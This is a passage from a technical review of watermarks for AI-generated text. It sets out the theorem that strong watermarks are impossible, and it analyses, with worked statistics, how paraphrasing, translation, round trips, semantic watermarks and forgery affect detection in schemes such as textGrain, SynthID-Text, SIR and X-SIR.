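Zhang and colleagues distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as plain copying or a limited number of edits. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks, even when the person removing the mark has no key and doesn't know which method the provider used. It makes two assumptions about that person:

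- They have a judge of quality, which can tell whether an altered text is still at least as good an answer to the original request.
- They have a way to make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and chains of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through bad ones.

The proof resembles shuffling a pack of cards. After one shuffle, much of the original order remains, but after enough of them the order no longer depends on how the pack started. Here each shuffle is a small change to the text, which the person keeps if the judge approves and otherwise discards. The starting text depends on the key, because the provider used the key to choose its words, but the changes and the judge do not. After enough changes, the text is therefore effectively a random good answer, and the detector flags it no more often than text written without the key.

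The simplest version of the theorem guarantees success with a probability of only about half of one minus the detector's false positive rate, or 45% if that rate is 10%. The probability is halved because this version assumes connecting chains only for starting texts of at least median quality. If the assumption covers nearly all starting texts, the guaranteed probability rises to almost one minus the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues also removed three published watermarks in a trial on short texts, and another AI model judged the loss of quality to be slight.

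An obvious objection is that some texts, such as the solution to a set of equations, can't change without becoming wrong. Zhang and colleagues answer that such a text can't carry a watermark in the first place. This is persuasive for those texts, but where a text does have good alternatives, it doesn't follow that small edits can lead from one to another without making the text worse along the way.

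The theorem also applies less to ordinary rewriting than its title suggests, because it concerns rewriting that preserves a text's quality but not necessarily its meaning. A student who wants a passing grade may accept any essay that would earn one, even if it ends up arguing something else. A shop owner who rewords a product description needs it to describe the same product. Preserving the meaning leaves far fewer texts to move through, and the theorem doesn't promise that the rewriter can reach an unmarked one.

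### Tests of the two assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They generated 270 texts using a green-list watermark and two semantic watermarks, then put them through chains of up to a thousand changes.

Researchers tested whether a chain of alterations removes all trace of the starting text by showing a language model an altered text and two possible originals, then asking which one it came from. If the chain had run long enough for the proof to apply, the model could only have guessed. Over 4,555 tests, the first model was right 98.8% of the time, and stronger models resolved the remaining cases.

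That is good evidence that the proof's guarantee did not apply to these texts, but it isn't evidence that the marks survived. A story can keep its plot and its characters' names after losing every marked sequence of words, just as a German translation is easy to match to its English original. A person removing a mark needs to continue the chain only until the text carries no trace of the key, which may take far fewer changes than making the story unrecognizable.

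They tested automated judges of quality against 795 human comparisons. The best, a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 77%, where 100% is perfect agreement. Its mistakes accumulate over a long chain of changes, because each approved change becomes the basis for the next.

Across 21 pairings of a watermark with a way of changing the text, the mark disappeared in an average of 26% of cases. Volunteers then compared samples of the apparent successes with the originals and judged about 60% of them to be worse. Excluding those lowered the average to about 10%. That average covers a range from zero for several pairings to 49% for the worst one. There were only ten volunteers, and they saw at most 20 texts per pairing.

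The 26% would also have been higher with a stricter detector. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a mark as removed only if the score fell below a level that about 2% of unmarked texts exceed. A provider that wants to falsely flag only one unmarked text in a thousand has to set a higher threshold, which would miss some of the texts counted here as still marked.

They also raise an objection to the assumption about chains. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* might both be good answers to a request for a story, but a text halfway between them would probably be a mess. Good answers may therefore form separate islands that small, quality-preserving steps cannot connect. This objection weakens the proof more than its conclusion, because removing a watermark doesn't require turning one story into another. There may be plenty of unmarked versions on the *Star Wars* island itself.

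The finding about judges is the part of this reply most likely to be out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) predicted in *Watermarking in the Sand* that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as AI improves. Harel-Canada and colleagues concede that better judges could make removal practical.

### Cost, quality and the length of the text

Watermark designers mostly accept the theorem and aim for weaker guarantees. *CORE-BREW* (2026) presents a watermark designed to withstand moderate edits, and concedes that aggressive enough rewriting can destroy most token-based marks. Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, prove that someone who doesn't know too much about what high-quality text looks like cannot remove their mark from a model without ruining the model. Their proof concerns changes to the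 model itself, so it doesn't cover paraphrasing of the model's output.

Weak watermarks can come with guarantees. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that a watermark can survive edits to a fixed share of a text, provided that the model has enough freedom at each token. That share is roughly the seventh power of a small constant, so the result is a proof of principle and doesn't protect against paraphrase. Barak, a co-author of the impossibility theorem, says in a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, that weak watermarks can still be useful. Examples in the impossibility paper include keeping AI text out of training data and making it less convenient to cheat on assignments.

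The theorem does not show how much work it takes to remove a mark. It relates the number of changes to how quickly the rewritten text stops depending on the original, which nobody can calculate for real texts. In the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, one way of rewriting a whole document took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for a hundred steps. That would deter most students, but removal need not take that long, because a person can also paraphrase a text without a long chain of changes. A person who has an unmarked model of similar quality can use it to generate a new text instead.

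How much the loss of quality from rewriting matters depends on the use. A spammer can tolerate clumsy sentences that a journalist could not. Providers can make marks harder to erase, but Puccetti warns that if a mark survives heavy editing, someone can change a harmless answer into an offensive one and leave the provider's mark on it.

If some of the mark survives a rewrite, it is easier to detect in a longer text. If a rewrite of the 200-token example leaves only a tenth of the excess green tokens, z falls from 8.2 to 0.8, far below the threshold of 4. At the same proportion, a text would need about 4,800 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, for its expected score to reach the threshold. If a twentieth is left, it would need about 19,200. If a rewrite replaces every word without reference to the key, as a translation into another language nearly does, a longer text doesn't make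 the mark detectable.

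## How much of a watermark survives paraphrasing

A paraphrase seldom changes every word. An unchanged token still carries the watermark if the tokens that determined its mark still precede it. The number of tokens that still carry the watermark depends on how much of the text is reworded and on the watermark's window, which is the number of preceding tokens that determine each mark.

### Why scattered changes do so much damage

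Call the window h, and suppose someone replaces a share r of the tokens at random. A token is still useful to the detector only if it and all h tokens before it are unchanged. Each of them is unchanged with probability 1 − r, so the share of the evidence that survives is about

(1 − r)^(h+1)

| Share of tokens replaced | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
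| 25% | 56% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

When a watermark detector scores each token using the four tokens before it, replacing a quarter of the tokens destroys about three quarters of the evidence, because each replacement also disrupts the scores of the next four tokens.

The formula assumes that changes are spread evenly through the text, but many real edits are not. If someone rewrites one 50-token passage in a 200-token text, the detector loses those 50 tokens and the four after them, leaving 73% of the evidence. Scattering the same number of changes over the text would leave 24%. A student who rewrites the introduction of an essay therefore does much less damage to the watermark than one who changes a word in every line. Moving a sentence does very little damage, because it changes the preceding tokens only for the first few tokens of that sentence, of the text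 that now follows it, and of the text that takes its old place.

Synonym replacement probably weakens the watermark more than the formula predicts. Words that have synonyms tend to be the ones where the model had a real choice, and they carry most of the watermark, while irreplaceable words such as names and "of the" carry little of it. Replacing a long word may also remove several tokens at once.

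### How length makes up for lost signal

In the 200-token green-list example, z was 8.2 against a threshold of 4. As the table shows, replacing half the tokens under a one-token window, or a quarter of them under a four-token window, leaves about a quarter of the 50 excess green tokens. The excess falls to about 12.5 and z to about 2.0, so the detector will usually miss the text.

If the text is 800 tokens long and the rewrite is equally thorough throughout, the remaining excess is again 50 tokens. The standard deviation has only doubled, to 12.2, so z averages about 4.1. Because that average is so close to the threshold, the detector catches only a little over half of such texts. At 1,600 tokens, the average z is 5.8 and the detector catches about 96%.

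If a share s of the signal survives, a text generally has to be 1/s² times as long to be as detectable as before. For example, if a quarter of the signal survives, the text has to be sixteen times as long. Length can help detection in essays and reports, but reviews, emails and product descriptions are rarely long enough to make up for a serious rewrite.

### What OpenAI measured for textGrain

OpenAI's textGrain is a sampling watermark that limits the key's influence on word choice. 樊 (2026) gives an example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview with textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, for a Chinese science newspaper. A model finds "warm" and "cold" equally likely as the next word. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over keys, the chance is still 50%. Any one key only shifts the odds, whereas in Aaronson's scheme the key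 determines the word.

The designers set an "entropy budget", the share of the model's freedom in choosing each token that the key may use up. A small budget keeps answers varied but leaves a weak watermark. This trade-off is unavoidable because no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes, as *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows.

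At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo reports that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. In a separate test on 400-token texts, the detection rate was 92% before any editing. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced it to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

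These losses are about what the decay formula predicts, so a special weakness in textGrain isn't needed to explain them. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a detection rate of 92% at 1% false positives puts the average marked text 3.7 standard deviations above the average unmarked one. A rate of 66% puts it 2.7 above, and a rate of 17% puts it 1.4 above. So about 73% of the signal survived the lighter edit and 37% survived the heavier one. The formula predicts 73% and 42% for a window of two tokens, and 66% and 32% for a window of three.

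The detection rate falls much faster than the signal because the threshold, at 2.3 standard deviations, lies between the original average and the edited one. By the same arithmetic, a text with a quarter of its words replaced would need about 3,000 tokens (some 2,200 words) to be detected 92% of the time. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would catch about 4% of the edited 400-token texts. These are rough estimates because real passages vary more than the bell curves predict. The same calculation predicts that doubling the length of the psychology passages would raise detection from 80% to 98%, and OpenAI measured 95%.

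Li, who led the work, told 樊 that textGrain is mainly useful against people who paste AI text unchanged and has little effect on carefully reworked text. That is a fair reading of the figures.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study theoretically how few marked tokens can remain in an edited text before no detector can find them. They model a text of n tokens in which a share ε still carries the mark and the rest have no relation to the key. As n grows, ε shrinks like n^(−p), and the language model's uncertainty about each token, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely token, shrinks like n^(−q). In their basic setting, textGrain is detectable if p + q < 1/2, and Aaronson's scheme is detectable if 2p + q < 1.

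When the model's uncertainty stays constant, q is 0 and both schemes require the number of surviving marked tokens to grow faster than the square root of the length, which restates the rule from the green-list example. The schemes differ when the model has little freedom. If q is 0.4, textGrain needs p below 0.1, while Aaronson's scheme needs it only below 0.3. For a text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, this means about 40% of the tokens must keep the mark under textGrain and about 6% under Aaronson's scheme. The theorem describes what happens as texts become very long, so these numbers show the direction of the difference, not what a teacher would see with an essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute textGrain's stricter requirement to a detail of its construction, not to the entropy budget itself, so a later version might avoid it.

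A mark can also be weak before anyone edits the text, which means it can withstand less rewording. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces, and the replacements can lose the mark. In tests by Sander and colleagues on unedited 200-token answers, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, textGrain and SynthID-Text each reached a detection rate of 89% without speculative decoding. With it, textGrain fell to 67% and SynthID-Text to 50%. OpenAI's own method of combining speculative decoding with watermarking kept textGrain at 84% but made generation slightly less efficient. These are a competitor's figures.

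### Why the 2023 results look better

Kirchenbauer and colleagues got a more hopeful result in a follow-up to their green-list paper. When GPT-3.5 and programs built for paraphrasing reworded watermarked texts, the detection AUC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens. That looks far better than a 17% detection rate on texts twice as long that kept three quarters of their words.

Most of the apparent gap comes from the choice of measure. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of about 19% at 1% false positives, and OpenAI's 17% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83, so the two results could reflect almost the same performance.

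The remaining differences make it impossible to rank the two watermarks. Tilting the probabilities further strengthens a green-list watermark but makes the prose somewhat worse, while textGrain has to stay within its budget. The tests also used different models, texts and rewriting methods. A paraphrasing program may reword one sentence completely and leave the next nearly intact, whereas synonyms scattered through a text break up almost every run of words. A fair comparison would put the same texts through the same rewriting and set both detectors to the same false positive rate.

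### SynthID-Text under rewording

Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text more broadly in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*. They used a small open model to continue passages from the web and compared 200 marked texts of 200 tokens with 200 unmarked ones. They then applied synonym replacement, paraphrasing, round-trip translation and pasting into human writing. To address the weaknesses they found, they propose SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text with a semantic watermark.

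The reported figures are F1 scores, which balance the detection rate against the share of flagged texts that really are marked. The threshold for each test was chosen after the scores were known, to give the highest F1. The false positive rate therefore changes from one test to the next, and a provider, which has to fix its threshold in advance, could not expect to do as well. F1 can also make a detector look better than it is, because one that flags every text scores 0.67 when half the texts are marked.

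| Change to the text | SynthID-Text: marked texts caught | Unmarked texts flagged | F1 | SynGuard: marked texts caught | Unmarked texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 99.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Heaviest synonym replacement | 82% | 3.5% | 0.88 | 96% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% | 0.84 | 90% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Round trip through Chinese | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.71 | 68% | 7% | 0.78 |
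| Pasting into ten times as much human text | 99.5% | 53% | 0.79 | 98.5% | 22.5% | 0.89 |

After light paraphrasing, SynthID-Text still caught nine in ten marked texts, but only at a threshold that also flagged almost a quarter of the unmarked ones. The AUC was 0.91, which under the bell-curve assumption means a detection rate of about a third at 1% false positives and 12% at 0.1%. When the paraphrasing program changed vocabulary but not order, F1 was between 0.88 and 0.90.

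The 82% detection rate after synonym replacement seems too high. Nominally, the program replaced 70% of the words, which with a four-token window would leave a quarter of one percent of the evidence, or about half a token in a 200-token text. No detector could catch 82% of texts with so little evidence. The program probably changed far fewer words than the nominal share, because it stopped when it ran out of replaceable words and filled each gap with the most probable word according to a language model, which could well be the original. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's much lower figures for textGrain.

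Pasting watermarked text into a longer unmarked document leaves the marked words unchanged but dilutes them. If the 50 extra green tokens from the earlier example are in a document of 2,200 tokens instead of 200, z falls from 8.2 to 2.5. Added length helps a detector only if the added text is also watermarked. Scoring a long document passage by passage would find such an insertion more easily, but each additional passage adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise.

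Round-trip translation lowered F1 the most. With a small open translation model, SynthID-Text's F1 ranged from 0.71 (via Chinese) to 0.82 (via Japanese). SynGuard scored between 0.78 and 0.85 with the same translator, but between 0.93 and 0.94 with Google's translation service. Han and colleagues conclude that translation quality matters more than the language. A poor translator probably changes more of the original wording than a good one does.

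### Watermarks that follow the meaning

Token-based marks decay so quickly because changing one word also damages the mark on the tokens after it. A semantic watermark avoids most of this secondary damage. Han and colleagues build on a version called SIR ("semantic invariant robust"). An extra language model converts the text so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A trained network then converts the embedding into a positive or negative score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software adds these scores to the generating model's logits.

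Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and therefore similar preferences. If someone replaces "cold" with "chilly", the preferences for the next words hardly change, and those words still count as evidence. In the ideal case, only the replaced word is lost, so the surviving share is 1 − r instead of (1 − r)^(h+1). Replacing a quarter of the words then leaves 75% of the evidence, compared with 24% for a four-token window.

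A watermark is less likely to survive a thorough paraphrase, which replaces most of the words. Han and colleagues offer a proof that SynGuard's mark very probably remains detectable in any rewrite that preserves the meaning, but one step is doubtful, so SynGuard's test results are better evidence than the theorem. The proof assumes that the words the network favours change little when the embedding changes little. That covers the same word in a slightly different context. It does not ensure that a network which favours "cold" also favours "chilly", yet the proof takes for granted that replacement words will be favoured on average. X-SIR, a later variant, tackles the equivalent problem for translation.

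SynGuard gives semantic preferences a weight of 0.7 and SynthID-Text's signal a weight of 0.3, both when generating and when scoring text. Han and colleagues report an average F1 improvement of 11.1% over SynthID-Text across the tests. Under paraphrasing, false positives fell from 23% to 5% at almost the same detection rate, but 5% is still far too high for individual accusations. Han and colleagues describe SynGuard's robustness as comparable to SIR's, which suggests that the semantic part accounts for nearly all of the detection after a rewrite.

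Other semantic watermarks operate on larger units or on the finished text. SemStamp divides possible sentences into regions by meaning and uses the preceding sentence and the key to determine which regions are valid. The model writes candidate sentences until one falls into a valid region. A reworded sentence usually stays in its region, so a paraphrased text still has more valid sentences than expected by chance. Short texts are hard to detect because 200 tokens make only about ten sentences. If half the regions are valid, an unmarked ten-sentence text has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so even a watermarked text of that length with every sentence intact can barely be detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

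PostMark adds its watermark after the model has finished writing. It derives a list of words from the meaning of the text and has a language model insert them. The detector derives the list again from the suspect text and counts how many of the listed words appear there. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning produces much the same list and tends to keep many of the words.

Watermarks designed to survive paraphrasing take more computing time. In tests by Han and colleagues, SynthID-Text took 6.1 seconds per item, SIR 12.5 and SynGuard 12.9. SemStamp discards every sentence whose embedding falls in the wrong region, and PostMark needs a second pass by a language model. Doubling the computing time would matter to a company that answers hundreds of millions of requests a day, although a faster implementation might reduce the increase.

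The prose can also get worse. SIR shifts the model's probabilities much as a green list does, so it isn't distortion-free. Han and colleagues found that SIR noticeably raised perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. SynGuard's texts had lower perplexity than SIR's, though slightly higher than SynthID-Text's. Perplexity is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct or well argued, so these results don't show how readers would rate the text.

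Forgery is the least discussed drawback of semantic watermarks. They make it easier to alter a marked answer while keeping the provider's mark, since inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its advice but may barely change the embedding. Semantic preferences may also be easier to learn. A hash function favours an entirely new set of words when the context changes slightly, whereas SIR favours many of the same words in texts on one subject, so an outsider who collects enough of those texts may start to see the pattern. Forgery already worked against earlier watermarks in about 80% of attempts by researchers at ETH Zürich, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024).

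Han and colleagues argue that a forger without SynGuard's key will almost never reach the detection threshold. Their argument assumes that the forger's words are unrelated to the semantic preferences, which would no longer be true if the forger had learned them. Since those preferences make up 70% of the score, SynGuard's resistance to forgery needs to be tested by experiment as well as proved.

Li, textGrain's first author, names two promising directions: semantic watermarks, and detectors that combine a watermark with the statistical patterns of AI prose. But he told 樊 that both still face considerable technical problems.

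## How much of a watermark survives translation

A paraphrase keeps some of the original words next to their old neighbours, so a detector can still find part of the watermark. One-way translation removes almost all of it, because the translator chooses new words without the watermark key. When "grey" becomes "grau", the new word is no more likely than chance to be on the green list.

The few names, numbers and technical terms that come through unchanged help little, because the model had hardly any choice when it wrote them.

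### Translation and paraphrase compared

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) tests paraphrase and translation on the same texts. A small open model wrote 200-token passages with eleven watermarks, and GPT-4o mini then paraphrased them in English or translated them into German or French. The table gives detection rates for six of the watermarks at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The last four in the table are semantic watermarks, and DEW is the researchers' own.

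| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | In German | In French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| DEW (stronger setting) | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

After translation, the detectors for the green list and SynthID-Text flagged watermarked texts little more often than they would flag unmarked English ones. ATW did best after paraphrasing and worst after translation, so how well a watermark survives paraphrasing in English is a poor predictor of how well it survives translation. ATW ties its mark to the meaning of the preceding text, but not to the meaning of the next word.

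The higher figures in the German and French columns need caution. Schäfer and colleagues set every threshold on unmarked English texts, and they warn that the 1% false-positive rate may not hold in other languages. ATW flagged only 0.3% of the French translations, less than the 1% it would flag in unmarked English, which suggests that French text scores low with that detector. SIR flagged a fifth of the German translations, even though it has nothing that links "grey" to "grau". Enough shared tokens may have survived translation, or German text may score high with SIR in general. In the second case, SIR would also flag a good deal of German that people wrote themselves. Scoring some unmarked German texts would have shown which explanation is right.

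### Cross-lingual consistency

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, introduced the term cross-lingual consistency for a watermark's ability to keep its strength through translation. They measure it in two ways. One is the correlation between texts' watermark scores before and after translation, which is close to 1 if the texts with the strongest marks still have the strongest marks. The other is the relative error, the average change in the score as a percentage of the original score, which is about 100% if the mark disappears.

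The experiment used two open models: Baichuan-7B, which officially supports Chinese and English, and Llama-2-7B, which officially supports only English. Each model generated 200-token responses to 500 English prompts, using in turn a green-list watermark, SIR, and an "unbiased" watermark, which changes the token probabilities for any one key but preserves them on average across keys. GPT-3.5 then translated the responses into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

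The average correlation for the green list was 0.05 on one model and 0.10 on the other, hardly more than chance would produce with 500 texts. SIR had the highest correlations, but they were only 0.28 and 0.21. Average relative errors ranged from 84% to 98%. The green list's error on Baichuan was 93%, leaving roughly 7% of the original score. That loss would reduce z in the 200-token green-list example from 8.2 to 0.6, and a text would need nearly 10,000 tokens for its expected score to reach the threshold of 4. Even this estimate assumes that the remaining 7% comes from the watermark and not from how the detector happens to score other languages.

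Although French and German are much closer to English than Chinese and Japanese are, they did not preserve the watermarks noticeably better. This makes sense for a green list, because "weather" and "Wetter" look alike but are different tokens, which a hash function treats as unrelated.

He and colleagues also measured detection on summaries and answers that Baichuan wrote in Chinese and GPT-3.5 translated into English. The AUC was 0.61 for the green list, 0.54 for the unbiased watermark and 0.67 for SIR. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a detector with these AUCs would catch between 1% and 4% of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

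These experiments all use the same translator, so they isolate the effect of translation on each watermark. They don't show how well a commercial chatbot's watermark would survive translation, because the models are small and no large provider has deployed any of the three watermarks. The SynthID-Text results in the table above suggest that a commercial watermark would do no better.

### How X-SIR carries a mark into another language

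If a model wrote "grey" and a translator turned it into "grau", two conditions must hold for "grau" to count as evidence. The two words must share a score, and the detector must arrive at the same scores after "kalt und" as the model did after "cold and". SIR already comes close to meeting the second condition if its embedding model is multilingual, because phrases with the same meaning then have similar embeddings. X-SIR, which He and colleagues propose as a defence, adds the first:

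1. Before the model writes anything, a program goes through a dictionary of English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Whenever the dictionary gives two tokens in the model's vocabulary as translations of each other, the program links them.
2. All tokens that are connected, directly or through other tokens, form a cluster. "Grey", "gris" and "grau" would be in the same one.
3. At each step of writing, the embedding model and the trained network work as in SIR, but they produce one score for every cluster instead of one for every token. The score is usually close to +1 or −1.
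4. The software adds the cluster's score to the logit of every token in the cluster, then draws the next token as usual.
5. The detector repeats the calculation on the suspect text and adds up the scores of the words it finds there.

If the "grey" cluster scores +1 after "cold and", it should also score close to +1 after "kalt und", so "grau" adds almost as much to the total as "grey" did. Clusters can also combine words with different meanings. The German word "Bank" means both a bank and a bench, so a dictionary that lists both meanings puts "bank" and "bench" in one cluster. Such merging does little harm to detection, but larger clusters leave fewer independent choices for watermarking.

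X-SIR recovered a good part of the lost signal in translations between English and Chinese and from English into Japanese. Compared with SIR, the AUC rose by 0.221 on average and the detection rate by 45 percentage points. Where He and colleagues state the false positive rate, it is 10%. Text quality was about the same as SIR's. In French and German, the correlation improved but the relative error did not. He and colleagues attribute this to Baichuan's vocabulary, which covers Chinese and Japanese better. Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found that methods of this type fail in languages with less support.

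The gain looks smaller in Schäfer and colleagues' table, where X-SIR beats SIR by eight points in German and three in French. They used a different model and a much stricter threshold, and French and German were already X-SIR's weaker languages.

Their own watermark, DEW, doesn't need a dictionary. It embeds each candidate word separately from the preceding text, scrambles both embeddings with a secret key, and scores the word by how closely they align. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so they get similar scores in any language that the embeddings cover well. At its stronger setting, DEW caught half of the German translations and 30% of the French ones, more than any other watermark in the test, but with some loss of text quality. When GPT-4o mini compared marked and unmarked passages, the unmarked ones won more often, by a margin of 11% of all pairs. The margin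 was 20% for X-SIR and close to zero for SynthID-Text.

### Other languages and directions

Most of this evidence concerns translation out of English. In *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested translation between English and each of Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, in both directions. They compared a green list, Unigram (a variant that uses one green list for the whole text), Aaronson's sampling watermark and X-SIR. They translated with small open models from the OPUS-MT family.

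The green list did worst on translations from Arabic into English, with an AUC of 0.55. With about 100 texts per test, an AUC has a margin of error of about 0.08, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing. The AUC of Aaronson's scheme fell sharply in every direction, which Al Ghanim and colleagues attribute to its four-token window. A long window is only part of the problem, because translation also replaces the words themselves. Unigram has no window, so a surviving word still counts even if all its neighbours have changed, yet its AUC fell to 0.57 between English and Arabic.

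X-SIR held up better under translation into English than out of it. Al Ghanim and colleagues found that X-SIR's clusters group English words more consistently than words from the other languages. Translating a text back into its original language also restored some of the signal, and they suggest that a detector could translate non-English texts into English before testing them. Mohamed and Gubri's detector goes further, searching 133 languages for the back-translation with the strongest signal. Each extra language gives an unmarked text another chance of a high score, so the threshold has to rise.

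Al Ghanim and colleagues' study covers more varied languages than He and colleagues' does, but it can't isolate the effect of language. It used one model for Arabic and another for Chinese and Indonesian, so differences between languages may come from the models. OPUS-MT's quality also varies by language pair.

### What a round trip brings back

A round trip brings the text back to its original language, so the original words can reappear. In the earlier example, the version that came back from German, "The weather was cold and grey today", had four of the six original word pairs. Real round trips change more than that, and *ChainMark* measures how much.

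*ChainMark* (Li-Chen and Kim, 2026) proposes a watermark that uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into five groups arranged in a circle. At about half the positions, those where the model is least certain, the software allows only words from the group that follows the previous word's group. The detector counts how often consecutive words move one step around the circle. This happens about 20% of the time in unmarked text and should happen about 60% of the time in marked text.

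A step counts as evidence only if both of its words survive, so the decay formula for paraphrasing applies, with a window of one token. If a rewrite replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, the surviving share of the signal is

(1 − δ)²

To test whether the formula also describes translation, Li-Chen and Kim took 300 outputs of 200 tokens each from three open models, covering code, factual answers, encyclopedic explanations and creative writing. They used the open translation model NLLB-200 to translate each output into French, German, Russian and Chinese and back, and measured δ by comparing the tokens before and after.

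| Language of the round trip | Share of tokens changed | Signal predicted by (1 − δ)² | Detection rate, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | about 69% | 10% | 78–86% |
| German | about 69% | 10% | 75–92% |
| Russian | about 69% | 10% | 78–92% |
| Chinese | about 81% | 4% | 66–77% |

In all four languages, at least as much of the signal survived as the formula predicted, and for the Chinese round trip it must have been much more. Unedited ChainMark texts score about 25 standard deviations above chance, so the predicted 4% of the signal would leave a score of 1. Catching nearly three quarters of the texts at a threshold of 2.3 requires an average score of about 3, or 12% of the signal. The formula assumes that changes are random, but a translator often rewrites one phrase completely and returns the next one intact. A phrase that only moves also keeps its word pairs, even though some of its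 words count as changed.

The detection rates are high mainly because ChainMark starts with a strong mark. A tenth of ChainMark's 25 is still just enough to pass the threshold, while a tenth of the green-list example's 8.2 is not. To make the mark that strong, the software excludes four fifths of the vocabulary at half of the positions. ChainMark's text had about twice the perplexity of green-list text, which suggests noticeably less natural prose.

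In a separate comparison, Li-Chen and Kim adjusted the thresholds to give a measured false positive rate of 1%. ChainMark caught 68% of texts after they were translated into Chinese and back, and the green list caught 13%, but the green list had caught only 67% before translation. The formula predicts the same proportional loss for a one-token green list, so the comparison mostly shows the advantage of a stronger mark. It also doesn't show how well either mark survives one-way translation, which Li-Chen and Kim did not test. ChainMark assigns words to groups without regard to meaning, so a text translated into German and not translated back should score no better than chance.

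Longer texts can make up for some of the signal lost in a round trip, because part of the signal survives. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, tested a green-list watermark for diffusion models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. Translating texts into Chinese and back with GPT-5 nano weakened detection, but detection improved as the texts grew longer. How much of the watermark survives also depends on the translator, as the range of Han and colleagues' round-trip results for SynGuard showed. Summarising a text in another language probably removes at least as much of the watermark as translating it, because a summary also drops most of the sentences.

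### When the translator adds its own mark

If the translator is a watermarked model, the text loses its original watermark and gains the translator's. Suppose Gemini drafts a report in English and Claude translates it into Spanish. The Spanish text would carry Claude's watermark, and Google's detector would most likely find nothing. A test for Claude's watermark would correctly show that an AI processed the report, but it would point to Anthropic rather than Google. If Claude had also written the draft, the test would point to the right company, but all the evidence would come from the translation.

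The new mark may also be hard to detect. A translator has to follow the source text, so it has fewer free choices than a model writing from scratch. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.87 for its own watermark when two open models were translating. Under the bell-curve assumption, that AUC corresponds to detecting about 23% of watermarked translations at a 1% false positive rate.

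Even ordinary prose can carry a weak watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open models, using the configuration that does not distort a model's output. At a false positive rate of 1%, a simple detector found the watermark in 39% of English answers at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400 tokens. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the deployed versions do better, but a short translated email could easily test negative.

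The new mark can also mislead when a person wrote the original, such as a Finnish journalist who has Claude translate a column into English. As Nemecek and colleagues explain, a detector's false positive rate applies to text with no watermark, so it doesn't cover this case. Nobody knows how often readers will wrongly conclude that AI wrote such a text. This mistake will happen most to people who write in one language and publish in another. Many of them are non-native English speakers, a group OpenAI worried about in 2024.

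Marks added by machine translators therefore close part of the gap in detecting whether AI processed a text, but they don't help to establish who wrote it. They also depend on which translator people use, since open models such as NLLB-200 and OPUS-MT can run without a mark. Translation services that add no mark leave the same gap, and the law's exemption for assistive editing may cover some of them.

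Anyone who wants to check a translated text also has to know which provider's watermark to look for. Nemecek and colleagues point out that each provider has its own method and keys, that no shared detector exists, and that there is no agreed way to check a text that has passed through several providers' models. Running every provider's detector would be slow and would produce more false positives. With five independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, about 5% of unwatermarked texts would test positive on at least one.

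## Why watermarks fail more often in lower-resource languages

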